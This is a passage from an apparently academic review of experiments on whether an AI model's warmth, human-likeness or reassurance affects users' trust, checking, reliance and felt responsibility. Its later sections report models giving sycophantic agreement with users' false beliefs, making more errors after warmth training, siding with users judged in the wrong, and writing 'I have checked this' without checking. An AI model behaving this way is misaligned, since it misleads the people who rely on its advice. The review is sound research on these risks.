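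Tom made the software seem somewhat more human-like, but people did not hold it any more responsible for the card (p = 0.43). Participants also rated their own responsibility, but Christoforakos and colleagues do not report whether Tom changed those ratings, which would have been the more useful comparison. Across both versions, people who found the software more human-like felt slightly more responsible for the card themselves (r = 0.19 on one measure of human-likeness and 0.24 on another). This is the opposite of what the argument about tone predicts, but the evidence is weak because people who enjoyed the task may have given high ratings to everything.

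Perceived control was more closely linked to felt responsibility. People felt more responsible the more they thought they had controlled the design (r = 0.54), and less responsible the more they thought the software had controlled it (r = −0.35). The Tom persona did not change how autonomous the software seemed. A persona could still affect responsibility if it made users feel less in control, as Kim, Chen and Zhang reported in 2016 for human-like helpers in computer games.

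Tom's lack of effect conflicts with an earlier laboratory experiment. In *Attributions of responsibility toward computing technology*, Johnson, Veltri and Hornik (2008) had 391 people work with either a traditional interface or one with more social cues. Those given more social cues held the computer more responsible for both how the work went and its outcome. Tom may not have seemed human enough to have the same effect. He raised perceived human-likeness by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.9 for the clothed robot over the silver one in Hinds and colleagues' pilot test.

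*Beliefs and Attributions toward Computing Technology* reports a laboratory experiment with 152 people in which social cues changed how users' personalities and beliefs about computers related to their attributions. The same persona might therefore make one user feel less responsible and another more responsible, in which case an average across users could show no effect.

### Blame from people who were not there

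Many experiments on human-like machines ask people to judge an incident they have only read about. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave spoken instructions in some versions and vibrated the steering wheel in others. The voice made no difference to ratings of responsibility (p = 0.95). But when the assistant was active, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash and 43 points less responsible for avoiding one, on a scale from −100 to 100.

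Most participants called the assistant a tool but still gave it some responsibility. Longin and colleagues think the label "AI" explains this. Their evidence is a follow-up with 194 people, in which an active warning system without that label did not significantly lower the driver's responsibility rating. But the rating still fell by 17 points, and the follow-up was half the size of the experiment on crashes, so the label may matter less than they suggest.

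Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used the case of an AI-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018 to test how descriptions of AI affect credit and responsibility. Some participants read that an artist had used the AI as a tool. Others read about the AI as if it were an artist itself, and they held it more responsible and the human artist less so. The artist's position is something like that of a doctor using an AI assistant, so among the results from observers, this one best fits the worry that a human-like persona makes users feel less responsible. But as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, the second description changed what the AI seemed to do as well as how human it sounded.

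A personality alone can also lead people to blame an AI more. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo told 163 participants about an AI that had put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Joo also described it to some of them as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. These participants blamed the AI more than the others did, by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, but did not like or trust it any more.

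None of these ratings measures felt responsibility. A person who reads about a crash knows the outcome, has nothing to lose and is judging somebody else. The doctor has to decide before she knows the outcome, and afterwards she remembers whether she noticed the missing kidney test. Her feelings can also differ from any fair verdict, as those of Williams's lorry driver do. We also can't infer anything about her from a higher rating for the AI unless her own rating falls.

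People also have a motive to shift blame for their own actions that they lack when judging others. Joo cites an experiment by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which participants held an AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. If that holds generally, observers will underestimate how readily users excuse themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments with imagined loan audits, but the participants had done nothing wrong that they might want to excuse.

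### An assistant to answer to

A chatbot built on a large language model can keep up a persona far better than Tom could. The 2025 and 2026 studies that come closest to testing whether its tone changes felt responsibility each cover part of the question. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. These differ in tone, though an explanation also adds content. However, the study asked how responsible chatbots are for their own decisions, and some participants answered that users are the ones who have to check the output. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) varied three aspects of a chatbot's language to give it different personalities, and examined people's charitable giving decisions, perceptions and mood.

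A third paper, *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, studies style and responsibility in separate groups of people. Mello and colleagues first had 309 participants talk to a chatbot whose language was either more or less human-like. The more human-like language raised trust on every measure, and the chatbot's apparent attunement to users' emotions accounted for the rise in trusting behaviour. This supports the premise that a friendly style makes an assistant seem trustworthy. Another 430 participants read about the good and bad actions of an AI home assistant, and they blamed it more when it was more human-like. But they had not used the assistant themselves, so this is another finding about observers rather than users.

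The clearest result from people who used a chatbot themselves is about accountability, and it goes against the worry. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three goals for the coming month in one of three ways. One group typed in their goals without help, another first answered written questions about their careers and priorities, and the third discussed similar topics with "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. Everyone then rated statements about accountability, such as whether they would be "held accountable for achieving my goal by the goal-setting system".

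Among the 323 people who completed the study and passed its attention checks, those who had talked to Leon felt 0.43 standard deviations more accountable than those who had filled in the questionnaire, and 0.68 more than those without help. Two weeks later, Leon's group reported more progress than the group without help (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group (3.34). People who had felt more accountable tended to report more progress. Schimpf and colleagues estimate that accountability gave Leon's group an advantage of 0.15 points over the questionnaire group, but the estimate depends on that correlation because they did not vary accountability separately.

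Being answerable to an assistant is different from feeling that a decision is one's own. Leon's group did not report significantly more commitment to their goals than the others did, so they may have felt that someone would check on them without feeling that the goals were any more theirs. Even so, the result shows a gap in the argument about tone, which describes a partner as someone to share a decision with and leaves out that a partner can also be someone to answer to. If an assistant told the doctor that it would ask tomorrow about the kidney test, its resemblance to a person might make her order it.

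Schimpf and colleagues suspect that Leon's effect came from its name, its follow-up questions, the way it had people state their goals, and its invitation to check in later. They tested these features only together. They also compared Leon with a form rather than with a less friendly version, so its friendliness may have contributed nothing.

### Outcomes, cues and fixed totals

Moon and Nass's users took more of the blame with a computer like themselves, while Hinds and colleagues' students felt less responsible with a robot like themselves, perhaps because the outcomes differed. The students had just seen scores of 72% to 100%, which most people would call a success, and Moon and Nass's users also took less credit for a success with a similar computer. The students' lower ratings of their own responsibility with the clothed robot may therefore be partly modesty, especially as they gave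 that robot more credit but not significantly more blame. If so, those ratings are a poor guide to how the doctor would feel about an injured patient. Longin and colleagues found a similar imbalance among observers, who gave the AI assistant far more responsibility for preventing a crash than for failing to prevent one. Christoforakos and colleagues suggest that one reason Tom made no difference is that the birthday card had no clear success or failure.

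*Diffusion of Responsibility in Human-Robot Teams*, by Brauckhoff and Kunold, describes an experiment that could help test whether a robot's human-likeness changes how responsible people feel for a clear failure. Participants imagine applying for a job alongside Pepper, a commercial robot shown either with or without its head. Every team gets a poor score, and participants rate their sense of agency and divide the credit and blame. The researchers expected people to feel less responsible for the failure with the more human-like robot, but the paper reports no results.

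The studies also used different personas, and together they suggest that a human-like cue shifts responsibility mainly when it changes what the machine seems able to do. Describing an AI as an artist implies that it makes choices, and people shifted responsibility to it. Adding a voice to a car's warnings or a first name to card software implies little about choice, and responsibility did not shift. Chip seems to be an exception, since both robots did the same job, unless students assumed that a robot with a face understood more. On this reading, exclamation marks and praise alone would have little effect on felt responsibility, while a confident "I've checked his chart and he's ready" might affect it a good deal in any tone.

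The way researchers ask about responsibility can itself create a trade-off between the parties. Some studies, such as the loan audits, ask people to divide 100 points among everyone involved. If *k* parties share a fixed total and their shares have equal variance, the average correlation between any two shares is −1/(*k* − 1). This is −1 with two parties and about −0.33 with four, even if nobody means to shift blame.

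Joo used both methods. When 101 participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility for showing violent videos to a child, giving the AI a name and a hobby raised its share and lowered the company's. Both differences were barely significant, even on one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach. When participants in the vaccine and censorship experiment rated each party separately, the AI with a personality got more blame and nobody got significantly less. Joo suggests that separate ratings may make it harder for people to distinguish the parties' roles. A simpler explanation is that people do not think of blame as a fixed quantity. In Epstein and colleagues' art experiment, too, the AI and the engineer who built its learning algorithm were both held more responsible when the AI sounded like an agent. Mello and colleagues found that people who held the home assistant more responsible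 held its maker less responsible (r = −0.68). This is weaker evidence of blame shifting than it looks, because it is a correlation between people's answers, and if participants were dividing a total, part of it arises because giving one party more leaves less for the others.

Christoforakos and colleagues asked users of a machine to rate their own responsibility and the software's separately. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.30, far from the −1 that a fixed total would produce. Users who gave the software more responsibility tended to keep less for themselves, but many kept about as much as before. Suppose the doctor thinks after a bad discharge that she deserves 100 out of 100 for responsibility and the assistant deserves 30. If the two ratings had to add up to 100, she would have to give herself about 77, and a researcher would conclude that she had passed on nearly a quarter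 of her responsibility.

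## How a friendly tone affects trust, checking and reliance

On the rival route, a friendly tone makes a doctor more likely to follow bad advice without making her feel less responsible for the decision. Researchers have tested parts of this route several times since 2025 by varying an assistant's style while keeping its recommendation the same. None of them asked participants how responsible they felt, so their results are relevant to the rival route and to the original argument's first premise, that friendliness makes an assistant seem trustworthy, but not to the premise that links trust to responsibility.

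### Four outcomes that can change separately

*Trust* is an attitude towards the assistant, such as the doctor's belief that it is competent and honest, or her comfort in depending on it. *Persuasion* is a change in what she believes, such as how safe it is to send the patient home. *Checking*, which researchers also call verification, means comparing the advice with another source, for example by ordering the kidney test. *Reliance* here means signing the discharge on the assistant's advice.

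Trust, belief, checking and reliance can vary independently, so one does not always lead to the next. A doctor may trust the assistant completely and still order the test because her hospital requires it, or she may distrust it and follow its advice anyway because she has nine other patients to see.

A friendly tone can also change a clinician's confidence without changing her decision, because confidence comes in degrees but she must either discharge a patient or not. Suppose she sends patients home whenever she is at least 80% sure that it is safe. A cheerful reply that raises her confidence from 85% to 95% doesn't change her decision, while one that raises it from 78% to 81% leads her to send the patient home. Wording that shifts everyone's beliefs a little will only change decisions that were already close to the threshold.

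Trust and action can move in opposite directions. In the charity experiment by Genç and colleagues, 360 people talked to one of eight chatbots whose language was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality did not affect what people decided to give. But people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to donate more, even though they trusted it less, thought it less competent and felt worse. Measuring trust alone would therefore have given the wrong idea of which chatbots had more influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, interpret the result as people giving money to relieve the low mood the chatbot had caused.

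### Greetings, praise and emojis

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, ran the most direct test of warmth, with 407 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city considering a flood barrier that adjusts itself using sensors. Experts had identified the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they answered both questions again.

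Every assistant drew on the same prepared arguments and followed the same format, with a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing line encouraging the participant to re-evaluate the budget. The warm assistants opened by praising the question, with phrases such as "Great question", and added emojis. Half of the assistants, some warm and some neutral, explained their points with analogies and terms from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

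Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how much confidence in the experts fell, and reliance by how many people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. The assistant never told anyone to reject the budget, so this is reliance on its arguments rather than on an explicit recommendation.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting |
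|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The neutral assistant that did not tailor its explanations was the most persuasive. Adding warmth alone made the fall in confidence 7.7 points smaller, after adjustment for participants' personality and experience with AI (p = 0.022), and adding tailoring alone had about the same effect. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as with neither. Averaged across the tailored and untailored versions, warmth made a difference of only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). So warmth did not make the assistant more persuasive overall, and it made the assistant less persuasive only when the explanations were not tailored.

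The researchers offer several explanations but tested none of them. A neutral tone may have seemed more competent for a task that called for accuracy. Praise may have looked like a sales technique, and emojis can make a writer seem less competent in formal settings.

Reliance was common with every assistant. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% switched to rejecting it, while fewer than 10% of those who had first rejected it adopted the experts' view. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without talking to an assistant, so it is unknown how many people would have switched anyway. The assistant's style made no detectable difference. When the tailored and untailored versions were pooled, 57.1% of those who had first approved the budget switched after talking to a neutral assistant and 57.0% after talking to a warm one.

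Those figures are very close, but with 291 approvers the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way. The experiment makes a very large effect of warmth on reliance unlikely, but it can't rule out an effect of five or ten points, which would matter a great deal to a hospital that discharges thousands of patients a year.

The results on persuasion and reliance also conflict less than they may seem to. If participants rejected the budget whenever their confidence in the experts fell below a fixed level, and confidence was roughly normally distributed with the experiment's standard deviation of about 23 points, a 7.7-point shift in confidence would change at most 13% of decisions. The comparison between the two untailored assistants has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could have missed even a change that large.

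Warmth did not raise trust either, whether trust meant feeling secure about relying on the assistant or believing it to be honest and unbiased. That counts against the first premise, at least for this kind of warmth. Users did trust Mello and colleagues' chatbot more when its language was more human-like, apparently because it seemed attuned to their emotions. Stock greetings and emojis don't show that attunement, and a doctor who sees "Great question" repeatedly is unlikely to feel understood.

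Trust also predicted reliance only imperfectly. People who thought the assistant was honest and unbiased were somewhat more likely to reject the budget. People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less honest, yet were more likely to follow its arguments.

### Checking a cheerful chatbot

Participants in the flood experiment had nothing to check, because the experts and the assistant both gave opinions about an invented project. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used questions with correct answers. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time.

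The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis throughout and an offer to explore the topic further at the end. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and they earned £0.10 for each correct answer. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards whether they checked.

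Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people questioned the chatbot, consulted another AI tool or opened an ordinary website. Checking seemed to be mostly habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to open these websites. People were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong.

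Warmth did seem to affect what people chose. When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with the warm version than with the neutral one (p = 0.030). For a given participant and question, the estimated odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm version, although the margin of error runs from almost no increase to nearly four times. This is the best evidence for the rival route, because people checked the warm chatbot about as much as the neutral one and still followed more of its bad advice.

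Yazan and colleagues think that warmth makes people more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it conflicts with other sources and leaves them unsure. This explanation is less convincing because warmth's estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large, although it just missed significance (p = 0.057). A simpler explanation is that people were a little more likely to agree with a friendly chatbot whatever it told them.

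The result is also fragile. It is one of many comparisons in the paper, and warmth did not significantly lower the number of correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer probably chose another wrong one. Many people also dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

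The number of ordinary websites people opened was unrelated to how often they were right, perhaps because many stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. People who knew more about chatbots checked no more than others, but they were better at finding the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how careful a doctor is. Rereading the assistant's summary and ordering the kidney test would each count as one check, but only the test could reveal something the assistant did not know.

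Hardly any participants thought the chatbot's manner had influenced them. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust its answers, seven mentioned its warmth. Three saw it as a reason to trust the answers and four as a reason not to.

### Human-likeness and perceived risk

A friendly assistant might also make a choice seem less risky. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask an AI financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly style with small talk or a distant, procedural style. Participants rated how human-like the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

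The friendly writing style raised the average rating of how human the adviser seemed by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised it by 0.20 points, and the name made no difference. But none of these features significantly changed trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism indirectly lowers perceived risk by raising trust. They base this on differences between participants, not between designs. People who found the adviser more human-like trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in its recommendation. But people who see a chatbot as human-like may also differ from other users in other ways, so this correlation is weak evidence that a friendlier design would make an investment seem safer.

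The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points. Each extra point of human-likeness was associated with about 0.22 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and each point of that trust with 0.32 points less perceived risk. Even if both links are causal, the friendly style would lower perceived risk by only about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

Overall, however, before Reani and colleagues took trust into account, people who found the adviser more human-like rated its recommendation as slightly riskier. Among participants who said they knew a lot about finance, the direct link between human-likeness and perceived risk was stronger, and trust lowered perceived risk less. If a doctor with long experience of pneumonia responds in the same way, a human-like assistant might make her slightly more cautious.

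Participants rated the risk of the investment but did not decide whether to make it, so this study did not measure reliance or checking. In the quiz paper, Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

### Matching the user's style or tailoring the argument

Rahman and colleagues compared the effects of changing an assistant's manner and changing how it framed its case. They recruited 240 people in the United States who had invested in the stock market and asked them to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The market data were real, but the researchers hid the companies' names and chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order. Each participant then discussed the ranking with an AI, also running on GPT-5.4, which defended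 a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance, regardless of the participant's own. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again.

For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality test scores by adjusting its reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging. Independently of this, for half of all participants, it tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as occupation, age, income and household. Some participants therefore got both changes and some got neither. The AI had the same evidence about the companies in every version.

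The experiment matched the AI's style to each participant, so it is a better test of similarity, which Moon and Nass also studied, than of warmth. A very extroverted participant got a talkative AI with exclamation marks and emojis, while the same method gives a reserved person a quieter one. If some matched assistants were warmer than the standard version and others were not, any effect of warmth could disappear in the average.

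Among people whose AI matched their style, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% of the others. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People moved about as far towards the AI's ranking with matching (1.22) as without it (1.25), on a measure where the largest possible move was 4. If matching had any effect, it led people to reconsider their ranking without making them defer more to the AI.

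Making an assistant resemble the user may even reduce the user's reliance on it. In the flood paper, Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Basoah and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model that wrote in their own sociolect, the variety of a language that a social group uses.

Tailored arguments had a much clearer effect. With them, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them, and the average move towards the AI's ranking rose from 0.98 to 1.48. People who heard tailored arguments did not rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy, likeable, intelligent or correct, so the effect could not have been found from those ratings alone.

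Tailoring made the assistant less persuasive in the flood experiment, probably because it was a different kind of tailoring from the stock adviser's. An analogy from gardening may make a flood barrier easier to picture, but it gives a gardener no reason to reject the budget. The stock adviser based its case on things that could reasonably affect an investment, such as a participant's income and whether they preferred lasting value to quick gains. An assistant might similarly tell the doctor, "You run a crowded ward, and every extra night exposes him to infection." That argument could sway her in any tone, and a cheerful opening like "Good news!" would add little.

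Rahman and colleagues also asked people how much the AI had influenced their final decision, the closest any of these experiments came to measuring felt responsibility. Tailored arguments raised the average answer from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale, while style matching left it almost unchanged. Reported influence is only a rough substitute for felt responsibility, because a doctor can admit that a colleague swayed her and still consider the decision entirely her own. But if an assistant's manner made people feel that a decision was less theirs, at least some of them would probably report more influence.

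These participants moved towards the AI's ranking despite periodic reminders that the decision was their own. The researchers included the reminders in every version because earlier research had linked such wording to less resistance to persuasion. Telling users that a decision is theirs may therefore make them more receptive to the advice that comes with it. Every participant got the reminders, so the experiment cannot show whether they had this effect.

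Experienced investors rated the AI higher for ethics and sincerity than less experienced ones did (5.46 against 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7). They also felt less influenced by it and tended to move less towards its ranking. Knowing about investments may have let them think well of the AI without needing to follow its advice.

Tone sometimes shifts people's opinions. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, compared an AI's neutral explanations with explanations in other tones, such as formal, casual and humorous, across three tasks. Participants rated how much they wanted to see a film, how far they agreed with one side of a controversy (such as whether children should have homework), and how likely a defendant was to commit another crime.

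On the controversies, tone affected people's answers regardless of age, gender or personality. For films and defendants, its effect depended on the reader, and older people were generally more susceptible. The task about defendants most resembles a consequential decision, but the AI also supplied a risk score in that task, which may have left less for tone to influence. An opinion about homework has no such score.

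These differences between users mean that the averages in the other experiments could hide opposite effects on different people. Okoso and colleagues also found that very extroverted people's decisions did not always match their impressions of the explanations, so asking users which tone they prefer would not be enough to establish which one influences their decisions.

### Comparing the experiments

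No two of the experiments changed an assistant's style in the same way, and only one recorded whether people checked its answers.

| Experiment | What varied | Task | What the researchers measured | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues (flood budget) | Greetings, praise and emojis; tailored explanations | Approving an invented city's budget | Trust, persuasion, reliance | Warmth alone reduced persuasion; no detectable change in trust or reliance |
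| Yazan and colleagues (quiz) | Greetings, emojis and friendly closings | Six factual questions | Checking, agreement, accuracy | More agreement with wrong answers; no detectable change in checking |
| Rahman and colleagues | Style matched to personality; tailored arguments | Ranking three stocks | Trust, perceived influence, change of ranking | No reliable change from style; a large one from tailored arguments |
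| Reani and colleagues | Photo, name and friendly writing | Getting investment advice | Trust, perceived risk | No detectable change in trust |
| Okoso and colleagues | Tone of explanations | Films, controversies, reoffending | Ratings and predictions | Changed views on controversies; otherwise depended on the user |
| Genç and colleagues | Optimism, authority and emotion | Giving to charity | Trust, mood, donations | Pessimistic chatbots won less trust but tended to bring in more |

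These studies give the rival route only modest support. The quiz result fits it, but the flood and stock results do not, and friendliness did not reduce checking in any of them. The first premise of the original argument, that a friendly tone raises trust, has no better support, since greetings, emojis, a friendly writing style and a matched personality all failed to raise trust detectably.

### When participants have nothing to lose

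Participants were in no danger of drowning in the Harborview scenario and lost no money on the three stocks. Whether these null results apply to a doctor depends on how warmth is supposed to affect users.

People may treat friendliness as a shortcut and follow cheerful advice because it is pleasant. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion that Yazan and colleagues draw on, people rely on surface cues when they have little reason to think hard, and attend more to the arguments when the outcome matters to them. If the theory is right, emojis should have the most influence when the decision is imaginary, as in the flood scenario. No such influence appeared there, which makes a strong effect on a doctor with a real patient less likely.

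That inference calls for some caution, because participants can change their minds about an imaginary budget without consequences, while a doctor who reverses her decision has to explain herself to the patient's family and the next shift. Participants who have just heard several objections and are then asked the same question again may also assume that the researchers expect a new answer. If most people switch for that reason, the assistant's tone can make little difference to how many switch.

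The experiments also compared friendly assistants with neutral ones that were already fairly friendly. In the flood experiment, participants rated the neutral assistants' warmth at 4.49 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, and the warm assistants' at 5.41. People might respond differently to a really grave assistant, and the fourth premise depends on that response. Each participant also used the assistant only once. Months of pleasant exchanges could build a kind of trust that can't form in a few minutes, a limitation Rahman and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

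The flood experiment also had no correct decision, so even if the warm assistant had changed more minds, that would not have shown overreliance. The quiz had correct answers and a small reward for finding them, and there warmth did seem to do harm. But one result, with ten pence at stake, is not enough to show that the effect depends on having something at stake. Testing that would require varying both the stakes and the assistant's style in the same experiment.

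Another possibility is that friendly wording works by relieving worry. An experiment without stakes can hardly test this, because its participants have no worry to relieve. Yazan and colleagues similarly suggest that uncertainty mattered little in Harborview because a wrong decision had no personal consequences. The doctor, by contrast, knows that the kidney test is missing and has perhaps seen this antibiotic harm a patient. Her unease is what would make her order the test. A smiling emoji may not reduce her unease, but "You've looked after him so well!" might relieve it.

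## Reassurance, praise and agreement

Besides relieving worry, reassurance may change how responsible users feel. This effect may be more direct than that of a greeting or an emoji, because some reassuring sentences are about who checked what or who deserves blame.

### Four kinds of reassurance

Clinical psychologists who treat anxiety distinguish reassurance from support. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively*, define support as encouragement or help in coping with distress. People who seek reassurance want to feel more certain that they are safe from harm. "That sounds like an exhausting night" is support, while "The discharge is safe" is reassurance, even when said in a flat tone.

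Sycophancy differs from both because it sacrifices accuracy. Truthfully saying that a dose is safe is reassuring without being sycophantic, while agreeing with a doctor who wrongly believes she has poisoned a patient is sycophantic but not reassuring. Sycophancy also doesn't require much excitement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic about two standard deviations higher than other chatbots on the first two, but less than half a standard deviation higher on excitement.

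*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes reassurance as confirming that a person has taken the necessary precautions and passing some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. Reassurance brings only temporary relief, so people with the disorder ask again. This account is based on patients who seek reassurance excessively, so it may not apply to a doctor who asks once. The effect on responsibility probably also depends on what the reassurance is about.

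Factual reassurance, such as "the dose is within range", gives the doctor a reason to worry less. She can accept it and still regard the discharge as entirely her decision, as she would after reading the same thing in a reference book. The reassurance is warranted if it is true and the assistant has the information to support it, which for many drugs includes a recent kidney function result.

If an assistant reassures a doctor that "You made the right call" before she signs a patient's discharge, she may feel that somebody has decided with her. If it tells her afterwards, she may feel as responsible as before, but for something good. She can therefore feel less guilty without feeling less responsible, and a questionnaire that measures only guilt would miss the difference. Whether this reassurance is warranted depends on what she could have known when she decided. If she carelessly discharged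 the patient without a kidney test, the decision was still careless even if his kidneys turn out to be fine.

"Anyone would have missed it" is about the person, and it excuses her. It accepts that she played a part in the outcome but removes the blame. It is also a factual claim about other doctors, which an assistant can seldom support. Praise such as "You've looked after him so well" is also about the person, but it excuses nothing and may even be true. The danger is that she takes it as an answer to whether he is ready to go home.

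Reassurance is most likely to lower users' sense of responsibility when it is about the assistant itself, as in "I have checked this", because only then does the assistant offer to take over part of their job. Such reassurance is warranted if the assistant did the check and shows them how, but a language model can write the sentence without having checked anything. ChatGPT, for example, assured some lawyers that court cases it had invented were real.

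These effects on users' sense of responsibility are predictions. The experiments on sycophancy mostly concern reassurance about the choice, and none compares all four kinds.

### Why warm models make more mistakes

It is hard for a developer to make a model warmer without changing what it tells people, though it is possible in principle. Language models learn from what people write, and people who want to seem kind soften hard truths and tell white lies. People who rate a model's answers during training may also prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

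Praise and false agreement seem to be separate inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for responses with and without a given behaviour. They subtracted one average from the other to get a "direction" for that behaviour, which they could add to the activations to make the behaviour more common. When they added the direction for praise, the model flattered users more but agreed with their false claims about as rarely as before. Adding the direction for false agreement had little effect on praise or on agreement with true claims. They derived these directions from sums and simple facts, where it is clear which claims are false. A model can therefore praise users without agreeing with their false claims, but ordinary training may still teach it to do both.

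*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the published version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. To test how warmth affects accuracy and sycophancy, the researchers, at the Oxford Internet Institute, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. They then fine-tuned five existing models (trained them a little further) on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and disinformation.

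The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In the main analysis, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 points when a user's question included a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It stayed at 7.4 points when users said the stakes were high or low, so mentioning the stakes did not, on average, reduce the warm models' extra errors.

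The researchers tried to rule out other causes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score dropped, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but the effect fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length. In the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

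*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes the Oxford study's conclusion because the study had no models trained on the original, unrewritten replies. The paper adds that control, using three small models. Training on unrewritten replies lowered scores about as much as training on warm ones. Averaged across the three models, the two versions scored within 1.5 points of each other on the medical, trivia and misconception questions. The paper attributes the drop to the mismatch between long, rambling training chats and short test questions.

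This reply weakens the Oxford result but doesn't overturn it. Its experiments used about ten times as many conversations, and the training did broader harm. One model lost 27 points on a mathematics test after training on unrewritten replies, whereas the Oxford models kept their mathematical ability. Damage on that scale could make a smaller effect of warmth hard to detect. A mismatch in the training data also can't explain why the Oxford models trained in a cold style did not show a similar decline.

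The reply also contains evidence against its own title. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%. In a second set of training runs, with data closer to the test questions, all three models became less honest under pressure when every training reply was warm. They were also less honest than models trained to vary their tone by subject. But the instruction to be warm improved another model's performance in mathematics. These results suggest that warmth can make a model less accurate, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the method. Both teams used models that are now well behind the best, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unclear.

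The doctor faces a different danger here from the one in the four-premise argument. Because she seems to hope the missing test doesn't matter, a warm model might tell her that it doesn't. She could feel fully responsible, read every word and still decide badly, because the advice itself has changed. None of these researchers studied users, so they didn't measure reliance or felt responsibility.

### Sycophancy and admitting fault

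The experiments most closely related to responsibility are about personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

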